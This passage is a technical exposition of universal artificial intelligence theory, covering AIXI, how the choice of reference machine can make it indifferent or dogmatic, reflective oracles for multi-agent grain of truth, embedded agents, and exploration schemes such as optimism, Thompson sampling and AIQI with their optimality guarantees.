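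With these weights, the earlier bound on total squared prediction error, $\ln(1/w)$, becomes $K(Q)\ln 2$. If the true environment has a 100-bit program, the total is at most 69, however long the sequence runs. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, gives a similar bound for mistakes. Compare the universal predictor with one that knows $Q$ and still expects to make $L$ mistakes, because $Q$ is partly random. The universal predictor's expected number of extra mistakes is at most

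$$2K(Q)\ln 2 + 2\sqrt{L\,K(Q)\ln 2}$$

With a 100-bit program and 10,000 unavoidable mistakes, that is about 1,800 extra mistakes. The excess grows only with the square root of $L$, so the number of extra mistakes per prediction goes to zero. Hutter concludes that sequence prediction has a universal solution if we ignore the computation it requires.

$M$ cannot be computed exactly, because that would require knowing which programs will ever print another digit, and no program can decide that in general. Running more and more programs for longer and longer gives estimates that approach $M$ from below, but one never knows how close they are.

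### The AIXI agent

AIXI applies the same weights to environments that respond to actions. Write $V_Q^\pi$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $Q$. AIXI follows the policy

$$\pi^{\text{AIXI}} = \arg\max_\pi \sum_Q 2^{-K(Q)}\,V_Q^\pi$$

AIXI is therefore the mixture agent of the previous section with the longest list of environments that a program could generate, and it updates its weights in the same way. If the environment is computable, AIXI learns to predict the results of its own actions. But the self-optimizing theorem does not apply, because the list includes the pair of environments with two doors, and no single policy can succeed in both.

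Hutter nevertheless saw strong arguments that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", and wrote that it depends "(slightly)" on the choice of universal machine. He also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most $l$ bits and runs each for at most $t$ steps. Its computation time is of the order $t \cdot 2^l$, and $2^l$ is already about 10³⁰ when $l$ is 100.

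### Changing the reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language, so $K$ depends on which universal machine the designer chooses as the reference. Any universal machine can run another's programs using a *compiler*, a translating program of some fixed length $c$. Switching machines therefore changes a string's complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, a result called the *invariance theorem*.

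For prediction, each bit of the compiler adds at most 0.69 to the bound on squared error, so a 1,000-bit compiler adds at most 693. That makes the bound useless for predicting only the next 500 digits, but the addition matters less as the sequence gets longer.

When the agent has to choose actions, the same compiler can reduce the weight of the true environment by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹. The earlier bound on regret divides by that weight, so it grows by the same factor. If total reward lies between 0 and 1, regret can never exceed 1, so a bound that large gives no information.

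A loose bound doesn't prove that the agent will do badly, but Hutter's examples show that no agent can have a bound like the one for prediction. If a lock opens for one code out of 2²⁰, specifying the code takes about 20 bits. Suppose an agent learns after each try only whether the code was right. Whatever order it tries the codes in, there is a lock on which it fails 1,048,575 times before succeeding, whereas a predictor that sees the correct code after its first guess makes one mistake.

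Every agent has this difficulty with locks, but Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has a more serious problem. A bad choice of machine can make it fail at tasks that very simple agents handle well.

### Indifference and dogma

Their *indifference prior* is for an agent that lives for a fixed number of steps $m$ and has two actions, 0 and 1. The machine that defines the prior reads the first $m$ bits of every program as a key. If the $k$th bit of the key is 1, the machine swaps the agent's $k$th action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. All keys have the same weight, so for every program that rewards an action there is an equally weighted one that rewards the opposite action. Averaged over the keys, the observations don't depend on the actions. Every policy therefore has the same expected reward, and AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

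For more than two actions, Leike and Hutter's machine rotates the actions instead of swapping them. In a single round of the three-action game, the key would be equally likely to leave the actions in place, shift them by one place or shift them by two. Under the original weights, each action would be worth (87.5 + 70 + 40)/3 ≈ 65.8. The agent would learn nothing useful from more rounds, because each round has its own part of the key.

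The *dogmatic prior* makes AIXI follow any computable policy the designer likes. Let $\xi$ be an ordinary universal mixture, and let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like $\xi$ as long as the agent follows the chosen policy. If the agent ever deviates, $\nu$ pays nothing from then on. The new mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This mixture is still universal, since it gives every computable environment at least $\varepsilon/2$ times its old weight.

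Take $\varepsilon = 1/4$. The weights are then 1/2 and 1/8, so the agent assigns probability 0.8 to $\nu$ and 0.2 to $\xi$. Suppose the chosen policy is to stay put, which gives a reward of 0.3 per step, and that leaving would in fact give 1 per step forever. Even if $\xi$ predicts this correctly, the agent values leaving at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so it stays and its regret is 0.7 per step.

The agent's weights remain at 0.8 and 0.2 for as long as it stays, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ predict the same observations for an agent that stays. Unlike the agent that refused to spend one round on a test, this one would stay however far ahead it looked, because the possible loss lasts as long as the possible gain.

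In this example, realizability holds and the agent does not overestimate its reward, since it expects 0.3 per step and gets 0.3. The change of prior makes its predictions only slightly worse, but the agent misses out on 70% of the achievable reward as a result. The predictions change little because the new mixture gives every history at least one eighth of the probability that $\xi$ gave it, so the bound on total squared error rises by at most $\ln 8$, or about 2.1.

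Leike and Hutter's theorem covers any computable policy. The agent values deviating from the policy at no more than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, so it follows the policy as long as the policy's expected average reward under $\xi$ stays above $\varepsilon$. On a slot machine with several arms, such an agent can get stuck on any arm that sometimes pays. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can keep getting only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. If AIXI has a finite lifetime, then for any policy there is a universal prior under which it follows only that policy.

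There are exceptions when permanent loss is either impossible or irrelevant to the agent. An agent that cares only about the next reward does succeed at predicting bits, because the threat of a bad future doesn't affect its choices. Hutter's self-optimizing theorem, with its condition on discounting, also still covers Markov decision processes in which no mistake is permanent.

### Two standards of optimality that no longer help

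Hutter's proof that mixture agents are Pareto optimal applies to AIXI too. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy, including one that acts at random or does nothing, is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments.

Their proof assumes that some rival does at least as well as a given policy in every environment and better in at least one. The two policies must then act differently after some history that both could have produced. The proof then constructs an environment that reproduces this history and gives a reward of 1 forever if the next action is the one the given policy would take, and 0 forever otherwise. The given policy does better than its rival there, which contradicts the assumption. This environment is computable even if the policies are not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action.

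The other standard is *Legg–Hutter intelligence*, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007 as a measure of an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. It is the policy's average value across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_Q w_Q\,V_Q^\pi$$

AIXI has the highest possible score if the measure uses the same universal machine as the agent, but it can score close to the minimum if the machine is different. For example, one can construct an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to 1 forever. If this environment has a weight of 0.999 and the remaining 0.001 is shared among all computable environments as usual, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any policy that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. Other choices of machine can bring any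 computable policy, even one that does nothing, very close to the top score.

A high score therefore means that a policy suits a particular weighting of environments. AIXI is by definition the best policy under its own weighting. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of machine. The remedies they discuss add exploration that an agent relying on the prior alone would not do.

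### Whether the bad priors are contrived

An obvious objection is that nobody would build an agent on one of these machines. Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines unnatural, and hope the examples will help in the search for a natural one.

The reply is convincing against the indifference prior, because every program on that prior's machine is longer than the agent's lifetime, and the construction stops working if the agent runs longer than planned. A designer could exclude such machines by requiring short compilers in both directions between the chosen machine and some ordinary one.

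This test doesn't exclude the dogmatic prior. By Leike and Hutter's count, running the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes only about $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits, which is two bits when $\varepsilon = 1/4$. In the other direction, the compiler must contain a description of the ordinary machine, the policy and $\varepsilon$, so it is also short if the policy is simple. The test also requires an ordinary machine as a reference, and choosing one was the original problem. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by letting universal machines simulate one another at random, with shorter compilers more likely, and looking for each machine's long-run share, but no stable set of shares exists.

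A better version of the reply appeals to symmetry. For every program that punishes leaving, there is one that rewards it, and on an ordinary machine the two should be about equally long. Their effects would roughly cancel, so AIXI would go by the evidence. This argument has some force, because the theorems show that bad machines exist, not that typical ones are bad. But the effects cancel only if the two programs are almost exactly equal in length. If the punishing program is just two bits shorter, its weight is four times as large, which gives the odds of 0.8 to 0.2 in the example. Ordinary programming languages don't guarantee that the difference will be smaller than two bits in every situation the agent meets.

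*From AGI to ASI* describes universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of machine intelligence. That description is fair for its definitions and predictions, but researchers understand much less about how AIXI would act on any particular machine.

### Agents that are not on their own list

So far we have assumed that the actual environment is computable. AIXI itself is not computable, so an environment that contains another AIXI is not among the environments it averages over. When two AIXI agents play a game against each other, both have misspecified priors, even though each prior covers every computable opponent.

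This is an instance of the *grain-of-truth problem* from game theory. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeatedly play the same game against each other, where each holds a prior over the others' strategies and plays the best response to it. If every prior gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, so that eventually no player can gain more than a tiny amount by switching strategy alone. This condition is hard to satisfy because the class of strategies that players consider has to include the best responses to beliefs about that same class.

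*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do better if both cooperate but each gains in any single round by defecting. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 50 should start in round 49, and that strategy is also in the class. But if the class also includes tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer always in the class.

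Larger classes usually fail in the same way, because finding a best response to every member of a class takes more computing power than any member has. Including every possible strategy doesn't help, because there are too many for each to have positive weight. Simulating the opponent doesn't help either. If each player runs the other's program to see what it will do, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and neither simulation ever finishes.

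### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues' solution uses a *reflective oracle*, a device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. Each question is whether a given program, run on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the true probability is above $p$ and no if it is below $p$. If the probability equals $p$, the oracle may answer at random.

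The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability greater than one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always output 0. If it always answered no, it would also be wrong, because the program would always output 1. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, which is the case where the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

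An agent with access to the oracle can find the probability of another program's output without running the program. It asks whether the probability is above $p = 1/2$, then above 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on. Ten questions narrow the probability to a range of about 0.001. This avoids the endless simulation, and it works even if the other program uses the oracle to predict the agent.

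The class of strategies that programs can compute with such an oracle includes all ordinary computable strategies and the best responses to reasonable priors over the class itself. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that, as a result, a Bayesian agent like AIXI with this hypothesis class has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other, equally powerful Bayesian agents.

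No computer can implement a reflective oracle exactly, but Leike and colleagues proved that some reflective oracle is *limit computable*, meaning a program can produce guesses that eventually converge to the oracle's answers, though no one can tell how long that will take. No such oracle is powerful enough to decide which programs halt.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out that the 2016 work did not quite solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, because its convergence result applied to agents that choose actions partly at random. They complete the solution for players who know the rules of a repeated game and always play a best response. These players approach a Nash equilibrium even when every equilibrium of the single game requires randomising, which is surprising because a Bayesian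 agent never has to randomise.

Leike and colleagues explain that a grain of truth is not enough if the players don't know the rules, because a Bayes-optimal agent can still be dogmatic. For unknown games, Wyeth and colleagues prove convergence only for agents that explore by Thompson sampling, in which an agent samples a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while.

### Agents that predict their own actions

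AIXI also leaves itself out of its model of the world. It assumes that nothing in the environment can alter its policy, much as a person playing a video game does not expect the game to rewrite their brain. But a real machine runs on hardware that the world can damage or change. Researchers call an agent *embedded* if its model of the world includes the agent itself.

The most direct way to embed AIXI is to have it predict its own actions along with its observations, using one universal distribution for the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call this *joint AIXI*. Researchers had generally assumed, without proof, that it fails. One reason it might fail is that a hypothesis now gains weight by predicting the agent's actions well, even if it predicts the environment badly.

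Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can prevent learning even in a very simple environment that returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. The probability it gives to a match infinitely often falls short of 1 by more than some fixed amount.

The proof assumes that an adversary picks a sequence of actions that no program could generate. Joint AIXI might never act that way when choosing for itself, so how well it would perform remains an open question. The designer can partly fix the problem by rescaling the predicted probabilities at each step so that they add up to 1. Joint AIXI then learns every deterministic environment, even with adversarial actions. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to environments that involve chance.

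Wyeth and Hutter rate a version of AIXI built on a reflective oracle much more highly, since its own actions come from a process within its hypothesis class. They think its main limitation is that it still has unlimited computing power, so it is little help in understanding an agent that could improve itself by getting faster hardware or better code. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring had gone further in 2012, with a model in which the agent is just a collection of bits inside the program that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this model captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory.

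*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* develops self-prediction for several agents at once. Its agents have a prior over whole *universes*, with more weight on simpler ones. Each universe is a joint description of the agent and everything around it. Reflective oracles again ensure that the prior includes the actual universe.

These embedded agents favor simple universes, so they start out inclined to think that other agents resemble them, because a universe with two copies of one program takes fewer bits to describe than a universe with two unrelated programs. Each agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about what the others will do. Suppose two identical agents play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. In standard game theory, both should defect, because nothing one player does can cause the other to cooperate. An embedded agent cooperates because it expects that its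 copy will probably do whatever it does.

Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this is rational. *Evidential* decision theory counts what an action would indicate, while *causal* decision theory counts only what it would cause. The convergence result is also limited, because the agents only reach a state in which each one's policy is nearly the best response to its own beliefs. As with the dogmatic agent, those beliefs may be wrong about actions it never takes.

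### Missing probability as ignorance

The universal mixture's probabilities for the next observation add up to less than 1 because some programs print a few observations and then run forever without printing another. These programs stay in the mixture because no procedure can identify all of them in advance.

The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's chance of dying, after which it receives no more reward. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, know of no strong argument that death should correspond to a program ceasing to produce output. They suggest treating the missing probability as ignorance. The agent's beliefs are then a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions used in place of a single one. The set contains every distribution that results from dividing the missing probability among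 possible continuations.

An agent whose beliefs are a set of probability distributions needs a rule for choosing actions. Wyeth and Hutter study the *Choquet integral*, a generalised average that in this setting equals the lowest expected utility over the distributions in the set. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, this gives the same values as the death interpretation, because the worst possible continuation is a reward of 0 forever. AIXI's standard value function can therefore be read as a worst-case rule for handling ignorance.

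With other rewards, the two interpretations can lead to different choices. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses between action 1, which gives a reward of 1, and action 2, which gives a reward of 2 but has an even chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. A reward at step $t$ is multiplied by $2^{-t}$. Always taking action 1 is worth 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 is worth 2/3, so the agent should take action 1. If it means ignorance, and the only possible rewards are 1 and 2, then even the worst continuation gives a reward of 1 per step. Always taking action 2 is then worth at least 4/3, so the agent should take action 2.

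If all rewards are negative, an agent that interprets silence as death has a reason to seek death, which would stop the losses. A worst-case agent has no such reason, because it assumes the losses will continue. The worst-case approach also has a computational advantage, since a program can approximate the worst-case value from below for a wide class of non-negative utility functions.

Wyeth and Hutter add that ignorance alone is not a reason for pessimism. If 0 were also a possible reward in their example, action 2 would be worth anything from 2/3 to 2, depending on how the missing probability is distributed. A pessimist would take action 1 and an optimist action 2, and the credal set alone does not determine which is right.

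## Making the agent explore

An optimistic agent that takes an uncertain action at least learns what that action does. The agent that always played steady and the one that followed a dogmatic prior never learned the value of their other actions. Designers usually address this with *exploration*, making the agent take some actions it would not choose based on its prior alone, so that experience can correct the prior.

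### What exploration should achieve

Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter proposed two definitions of success in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). Both concern the gap between the best value achievable from the agent's present position and the value of its own policy from there:

$$V_Q^*(h) - V_Q^\pi(h)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, and values are scaled so that a reward of 1 at every step has a value of 1. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* in a class of environments if this gap goes to zero with probability 1 in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average of the gap over all steps so far goes to zero.

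Suppose one arm of a slot machine always pays 1 and the other always pays 0, and an agent pulls the bad arm only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. It makes 20 mistakes in a million steps, so its average gap in value goes to zero. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the gap returns to at least 0.1 with each mistake, which satisfies weak optimality but not strong optimality.

No deterministic agent is strongly optimal in all computable environments. To close the gap between its value and the optimal value, a deterministic agent must stop exploring at some point, and something better may become available after that. Kim and Lee cite Lattimore and Hutter's proof that for every deterministic agent, including AIXI, there is an environment where the gap keeps returning to nearly 1/4 or more.

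Random exploration lets an agent explore less and less often without ever stopping. If an agent explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, its chance of exploring at the millionth step is one in a million, yet the expected number of explorations has reached about 14 by then and grows without limit. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out that this schedule can miss features of the environment that appear only at widely spaced times. If an opportunity exists only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the agent explores at an average of two of those steps, however long it runs. With a slower decline in the exploration rate, the agent would still miss rarer opportunities.

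Both definitions compare the agent with the best it could do from where it is now, so they ignore past losses. An agent in a *trap*, a state from which it can never again reach good outcomes, therefore counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, even in the weak sense.

### Acting on the best hypothesis that still fits

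Sunehag and Hutter (2015), in *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate the problem with six squares in a row. The agent starts on the first square, where it gets 0 per step. The next four squares give −1 per step, and the sixth gives either +1 or −1 per step, depending on the environment. With a discount factor of 0.9, walking to the sixth square and staying is worth 3.12 in total discounted reward if that square is good. If it is bad, walking there and back is worth −6.13. At even odds, the average is about −1.5, so a Bayesian agent never leaves the first square.

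Sunehag and Hutter's optimistic agent would walk. In its simplest version, the agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the actual one, and it proceeds as follows:

1. Among the listed environments that fit the history, pick the one that offers the highest achievable value.
2. Follow the best policy for that environment.
3. After each observation, delete every environment that predicted something different.
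4. If the chosen environment is among those deleted, return to step 1.

In the repeated three-action game, this agent starts with bold, because bold pays 100 in A. If the payoff is 50, the agent deletes A and C and plays hedge from then on. If the payoff is 0, it deletes A and B and plays steady. Its total regret is 0 in A, 10 in B and 40 in C, whatever weights a Bayesian would have given the three environments.

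The agent can perform well without identifying the true environment. If its chosen hypothesis never fails, the agent receives exactly the reward that the hypothesis predicted. This is at least as much as the best policy could earn in the true environment, because the true environment was also on the list and the agent chose the most favourable hypothesis. The hypothesis may be wrong about actions the agent never takes, but those errors don't reduce its reward.

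This argument also limits the number of errors. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, so the total discounted reward is at most 10. Everything beyond the next 22 steps is then worth less than 1 in total. If the current hypothesis survives those 22 steps, the agent collects what it predicted for them and falls short of the optimum by at most 1. A larger shortfall is possible only in the 22 steps before the chosen hypothesis fails. With $N$ environments there can be at most $N-1$ such failures, since the true one never fails. Three environments therefore allow at most 44 steps with a shortfall above 1. Sunehag and Hutter's general bound, which is slightly looser, puts the number of steps with a shortfall above $\varepsilon$ at no more than

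$$(N-1)\,\frac{\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon(1-\gamma)}}{1-\gamma}$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Growth in proportion to $N$ is unavoidable in general, as the lock with 2²⁰ possible codes shows. Sunehag and Hutter get a much better bound when the environments share parts, which they call *laws*. If an observation consists of 20 unchanging yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible environments but only 40 laws, two for each feature. One failed prediction about a feature removes every environment that contains the failed law, so the agent can go wrong at most 20 times.

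The guarantee can require giving up expected utility. With even odds on the sixth square, refusing to walk has an expected utility 1.5 higher than walking, but the optimist walks anyway. The optimist also violates an axiom from Sunehag and Hutter's earlier argument for averaging, that an agent accepts one side of a bet exactly when it rejects the other. Their weaker axioms allow it to accept either side. They argue that this need not expose the agent to a sure loss, because it faces one choice at a time and may learn the outcome of a bet only by taking it. They show that an agent satisfying the weaker axioms has a set of probability distributions and accepts any bet with positive expected value under at least one of them.

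Optimism also differs from seeking information for its own sake. Suppose one option is worth between 0 and 0.3 and another between 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that explores wherever it is most uncertain would try the first option, even though the first option's best case is worse than the second's worst case. An optimistic agent would ignore the first option but try a third worth between 0.2 and 0.85.

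Sunehag and Hutter suggest applying the same rule to whole priors. The agent is given universal priors from several reference machines and acts on whichever gives the highest value. It is asymptotically optimal if every prior gives the actual environment positive weight and, from some time on, at least one of them always gives a value no lower than the true one. For example, an agent would leave if leaving had a value of 0.2 under a dogmatic prior and 1 under an ordinary one. The choice of reference machines matters less with this method, but it still has to be made.

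When environments involve chance, observations rarely rule one out completely, so the agent drops an environment when the history is much less likely under it than under the best-fitting one. This rule can fail without realizability. On the earlier slot machine, for example, the optimist soon drops the hypothesis of 0.05, keeps the false hypothesis of 0.8, and goes on pulling the wrong arm as the Bayesian did. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe optimistic algorithms as vulnerable to misspecification as well as to traps in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*.

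### Acting on a random draw from the posterior

In 1933 William Thompson considered how to test two drugs while giving the worse one to as few patients as possible. As Ortega and Braun recount, he proposed giving a drug to a share $P$ of the next patients if the evidence so far suggests it is better with probability $P$. Under this rule, a run of bad luck cannot permanently exclude the better drug.

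*Thompson sampling* extends this idea to other environments. The agent draws one environment at random, with probabilities equal to its current weights, and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. Then it updates its weights and draws again. For example, the agent that gives C a weight of 0.99 might actually be in A. If it draws before every round, each draw has a 1% chance of picking A or B, and either leads to an action that reveals the environment. On average the agent plays steady for 99 rounds first, losing about 5,900 in total, whereas the Bayesian agent loses 60 a round forever. If the environment is really C, the Thompson agent loses 40 or 20 once, when it eventually makes the test.

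*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) has the agent keep each draw for one *effective horizon*, the number of steps that account for nearly all the weight it gives to future rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95, for example, the first 59 steps account for 95% of that weight. This lets the agent complete plans whose reward comes only at the end.

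They proved that the expected gap between the optimal value and the agent's value goes to zero for any countable list of environments that includes the actual one. The theorem doesn't require that mistakes be reversible or that the environment have a limited memory. Ortega and Braun proved a convergence result in 2010, but only for finite lists and under strong technical conditions.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains the result using three kinds of environment the agent might draw. In the first kind, the best policy is also nearly best in the actual environment, so drawing one does no harm. If the agent draws an environment that is too favourable, it follows that environment's policy, earns less than predicted, and lowers that environment's weight. An environment that is too unfavourable loses weight whenever the agent draws one of the first kind and earns more than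 the unfavourable environment predicted.

Thompson sampling is not strongly optimal. In Leike and colleagues' counterexample, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. Another course of action gives no reward for two steps but might, from some unknown date onwards, lead to a state that gives a reward of 1. The agent checks less and less often but never stops, because that date may still be ahead. After the first step without reward, its best move would be to turn back, but it has committed to the policy for the environment it sampled, so it takes the second step too. With a discount factor of 0.9, this puts its value at least 0.045 below the optimum each time.

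Sublinear regret, meaning regret per step that goes to zero, requires another assumption. Leike and colleagues compare an agent that follows the best policy throughout with one that behaves as badly as possible up to step $t$ and then switches to the best policy. They call an environment *recoverable* if the second agent loses less and less value relative to the first as $t$ grows. In a recoverable environment, and under some conditions on discounting, any agent whose expected gap goes to zero also has sublinear regret.

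An exploring agent can still lose a lot of reward early on. In another of their examples, arm 1 of a slot machine pays 0.99, one of 100 other arms pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. Thompson sampling tries about half of the other arms before finding the best one, losing about 50 in reward. A Bayesian agent with a discount factor of 0.95 stays with arm 1 and loses 0.01 per pull. The Thompson agent would need about 5,000 further pulls to catch up.

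Other agents explore to learn. *BayesExp*, which Lattimore developed with Hutter, starts a burst of exploration whenever it expects to gain more information than a threshold that shrinks over time. It is weakly optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) introduced *Inq*, the first agent shown to be strongly optimal in all computable environments that involve chance. Inq requires a bounded horizon, and it is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more. If the prior has finite entropy, there is only a finite amount to learn, so the chance of exploring falls to zero.

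### Predicting returns without a model of the world

All of these agents plan with models of possible environments. Kim and Lee's agent, *AIQI* (Universal AI with Q-Induction), instead learns to predict only its own *return*, the discounted reward over the next $H$ steps. Before acting, it uses a Bayesian mixture of return-predictors to estimate the return that would follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small fixed probability $\tau$ it picks an action at random.

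The return from an action is not known until $H$ steps later, so the agent cannot add each return to its history as it acts. AIQI instead inserts a return only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$, and keeps $N$ predictors with staggered schedules. The predictor due to make a forecast then has all the earlier returns it needs.

Kim and Lee prove that for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI can be configured so that its gap eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$ with probability 1. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and a discount factor of 0.9, it is enough to act at random once in a thousand steps, round returns down to the nearest thousandth, look 66 steps ahead and insert a return every 104 steps. The gap may never reach zero, because the random actions never stop.

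The theorem assumes a grain of truth about returns, meaning that each mixture must include the true distribution of the agent's returns. That distribution depends on the agent's own policy, which in turn depends on the mixture. Reflective oracles again make this condition possible to satisfy. AIQI is the first agent without a model of its environment to have such a guarantee in general environments, but it learns less than AIXI from other agents' behaviour. If the history comes from another agent's policy, AIQI learns the value of actions when that policy follows them, which may differ from their value if AIQI acted well afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that AIQI can therefore fail where AIXI would succeed.

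### Sampling actions from a mixture over behaviour

Ortega (2026), in *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, drops maximisation. His agent has a universal prior over programs that generate whole interactions, including the agent's actions. It draws a program according to the current weights and takes the action that program would produce. In Ortega and Braun's earlier work, each hypothesis paired an environment with the best policy for it, which made this procedure a form of Thompson sampling. In the new proposal, the actions in a hypothesis need not serve any goal.

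Only observations change the programs' weights. Suppose two programs make the same predictions about how the world responds but different predictions about what the agent will do. If the agent counted its own actions as evidence, it would favour whichever program happened to predict its last random choice, despite having learned nothing about the world.

The agent learns how to act from examples. At certain points in the interaction, such as after a question, a coin flip decides whether the world supplies the next entry or the agent has to. The target for the agent is the entry that the world would have supplied. Let $D_t$ be the KL divergence of the agent's action probabilities from the target's at its $t$th turn, $w$ the prior weight of the program that generates the world's entries, and $r$ an upper limit on the odds that a turn falls to the agent. Ortega proves that

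$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[D_t] \;\le\; r\,\ln\frac{1}{w}$$

The proof relies on the coin being independent of what the entry would be, given the history. The expected divergence on the agent's turns therefore equals the expected divergence on the world's turns multiplied by the odds that the agent acts. The usual bound on prediction error limits the divergence on the world's turns, so multiplying that bound by the odds limits the divergence on the agent's turns. If the target is deterministic, this second bound also limits the expected number of wrong actions. With a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and a fair coin, the limit is about 69. If the agent acts nine times out of ten, it is about 624.

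The bound can fail if the world answers only the easy questions, or if the agent can tell in advance whether it or the world will answer. Even when the bound holds, it ensures only that the agent behaves like its examples. If the examples in environment A all show the hedged action, the agent learns to hedge and forgoes 25 per round. Ortega says that the result guarantees neither high reward nor safety. But an agent that copies good examples can do well without testing the bad actions itself.

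### Trying everything, including the traps

An agent that is asymptotically optimal in all computable environments has to test bad actions too. Cohen and colleagues' 2020 paper proves that if a recognisable situation keeps recurring, a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable course of action in it infinitely often, for any number of steps.

Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions seven times and then never again. There is a computable environment that behaves exactly like the actual one until the eighth attempt, then gives the maximum reward forever. The agent's history fits both environments equally well. In the second environment the agent keeps passing up a value of 1, so it is not optimal there, which contradicts the assumption. The proof works only if the actual environment offers no way to get nearly maximal reward forever, since an agent already getting such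 rewards could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq try everything even without this condition.

Suppose that in some recurring situation, a sequence of actions would destroy the agent with a probability of at least 1%. The agent's chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and its chance of surviving 1,000 is at most 0.004%. With probability 1, the agent is eventually either destroyed or left with no such opportunity. Cohen and colleagues call the latter outcome incapacitation because, they argue, an advanced agent in the real world could lose every means of destroying itself only by losing much of its ability to act. The same result holds for a weakly optimal agent, but only for opportunities that keep arising with some minimum frequency.

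The theorem does not specify when the disaster will happen, and it does not apply in environments where nothing can seriously harm the agent. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes such environments by requiring that every state be reachable from every other. The theorem also does not apply to an optimistic agent with a finite list of environments, because the agent's guarantee covers only those environments. Such an agent enters a trap only if doing so leads to the highest value possible in any listed environment that still fits its history. AIQI, by contrast, will eventually try every short sequence of actions, because its rate of random exploration never falls.

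Cohen and colleagues see some sense in the Bayesian agent's refusal to keep testing. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown date and 1 after it. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the date never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, testing the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. If a test at step 100 fails, however, the probability that the date will never come is at least 102/103. Testing again is then worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops. It may miss a reward of 1 forever, but a prior that makes it stop could also keep it out of a trap. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and it bothered him that he could never safely find out.

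### The two doors

Hutter's two doors, mentioned earlier, show that no method of exploring can solve the general problem. Suppose the good door gives a reward of 1 forever and the bad one gives 0, and nothing indicates which is which. The agent must open one and cannot come back.

Let $p$ be the probability that a policy opens the left door. The expected regret per step is $1-p$ if the left door is the good one and $p$ if the right door is. These add up to 1, so at least one is 1/2 or more. No policy can therefore guarantee an expected regret below 1/2, and choosing a door by flipping a fair coin gives exactly 1/2 in both cases.

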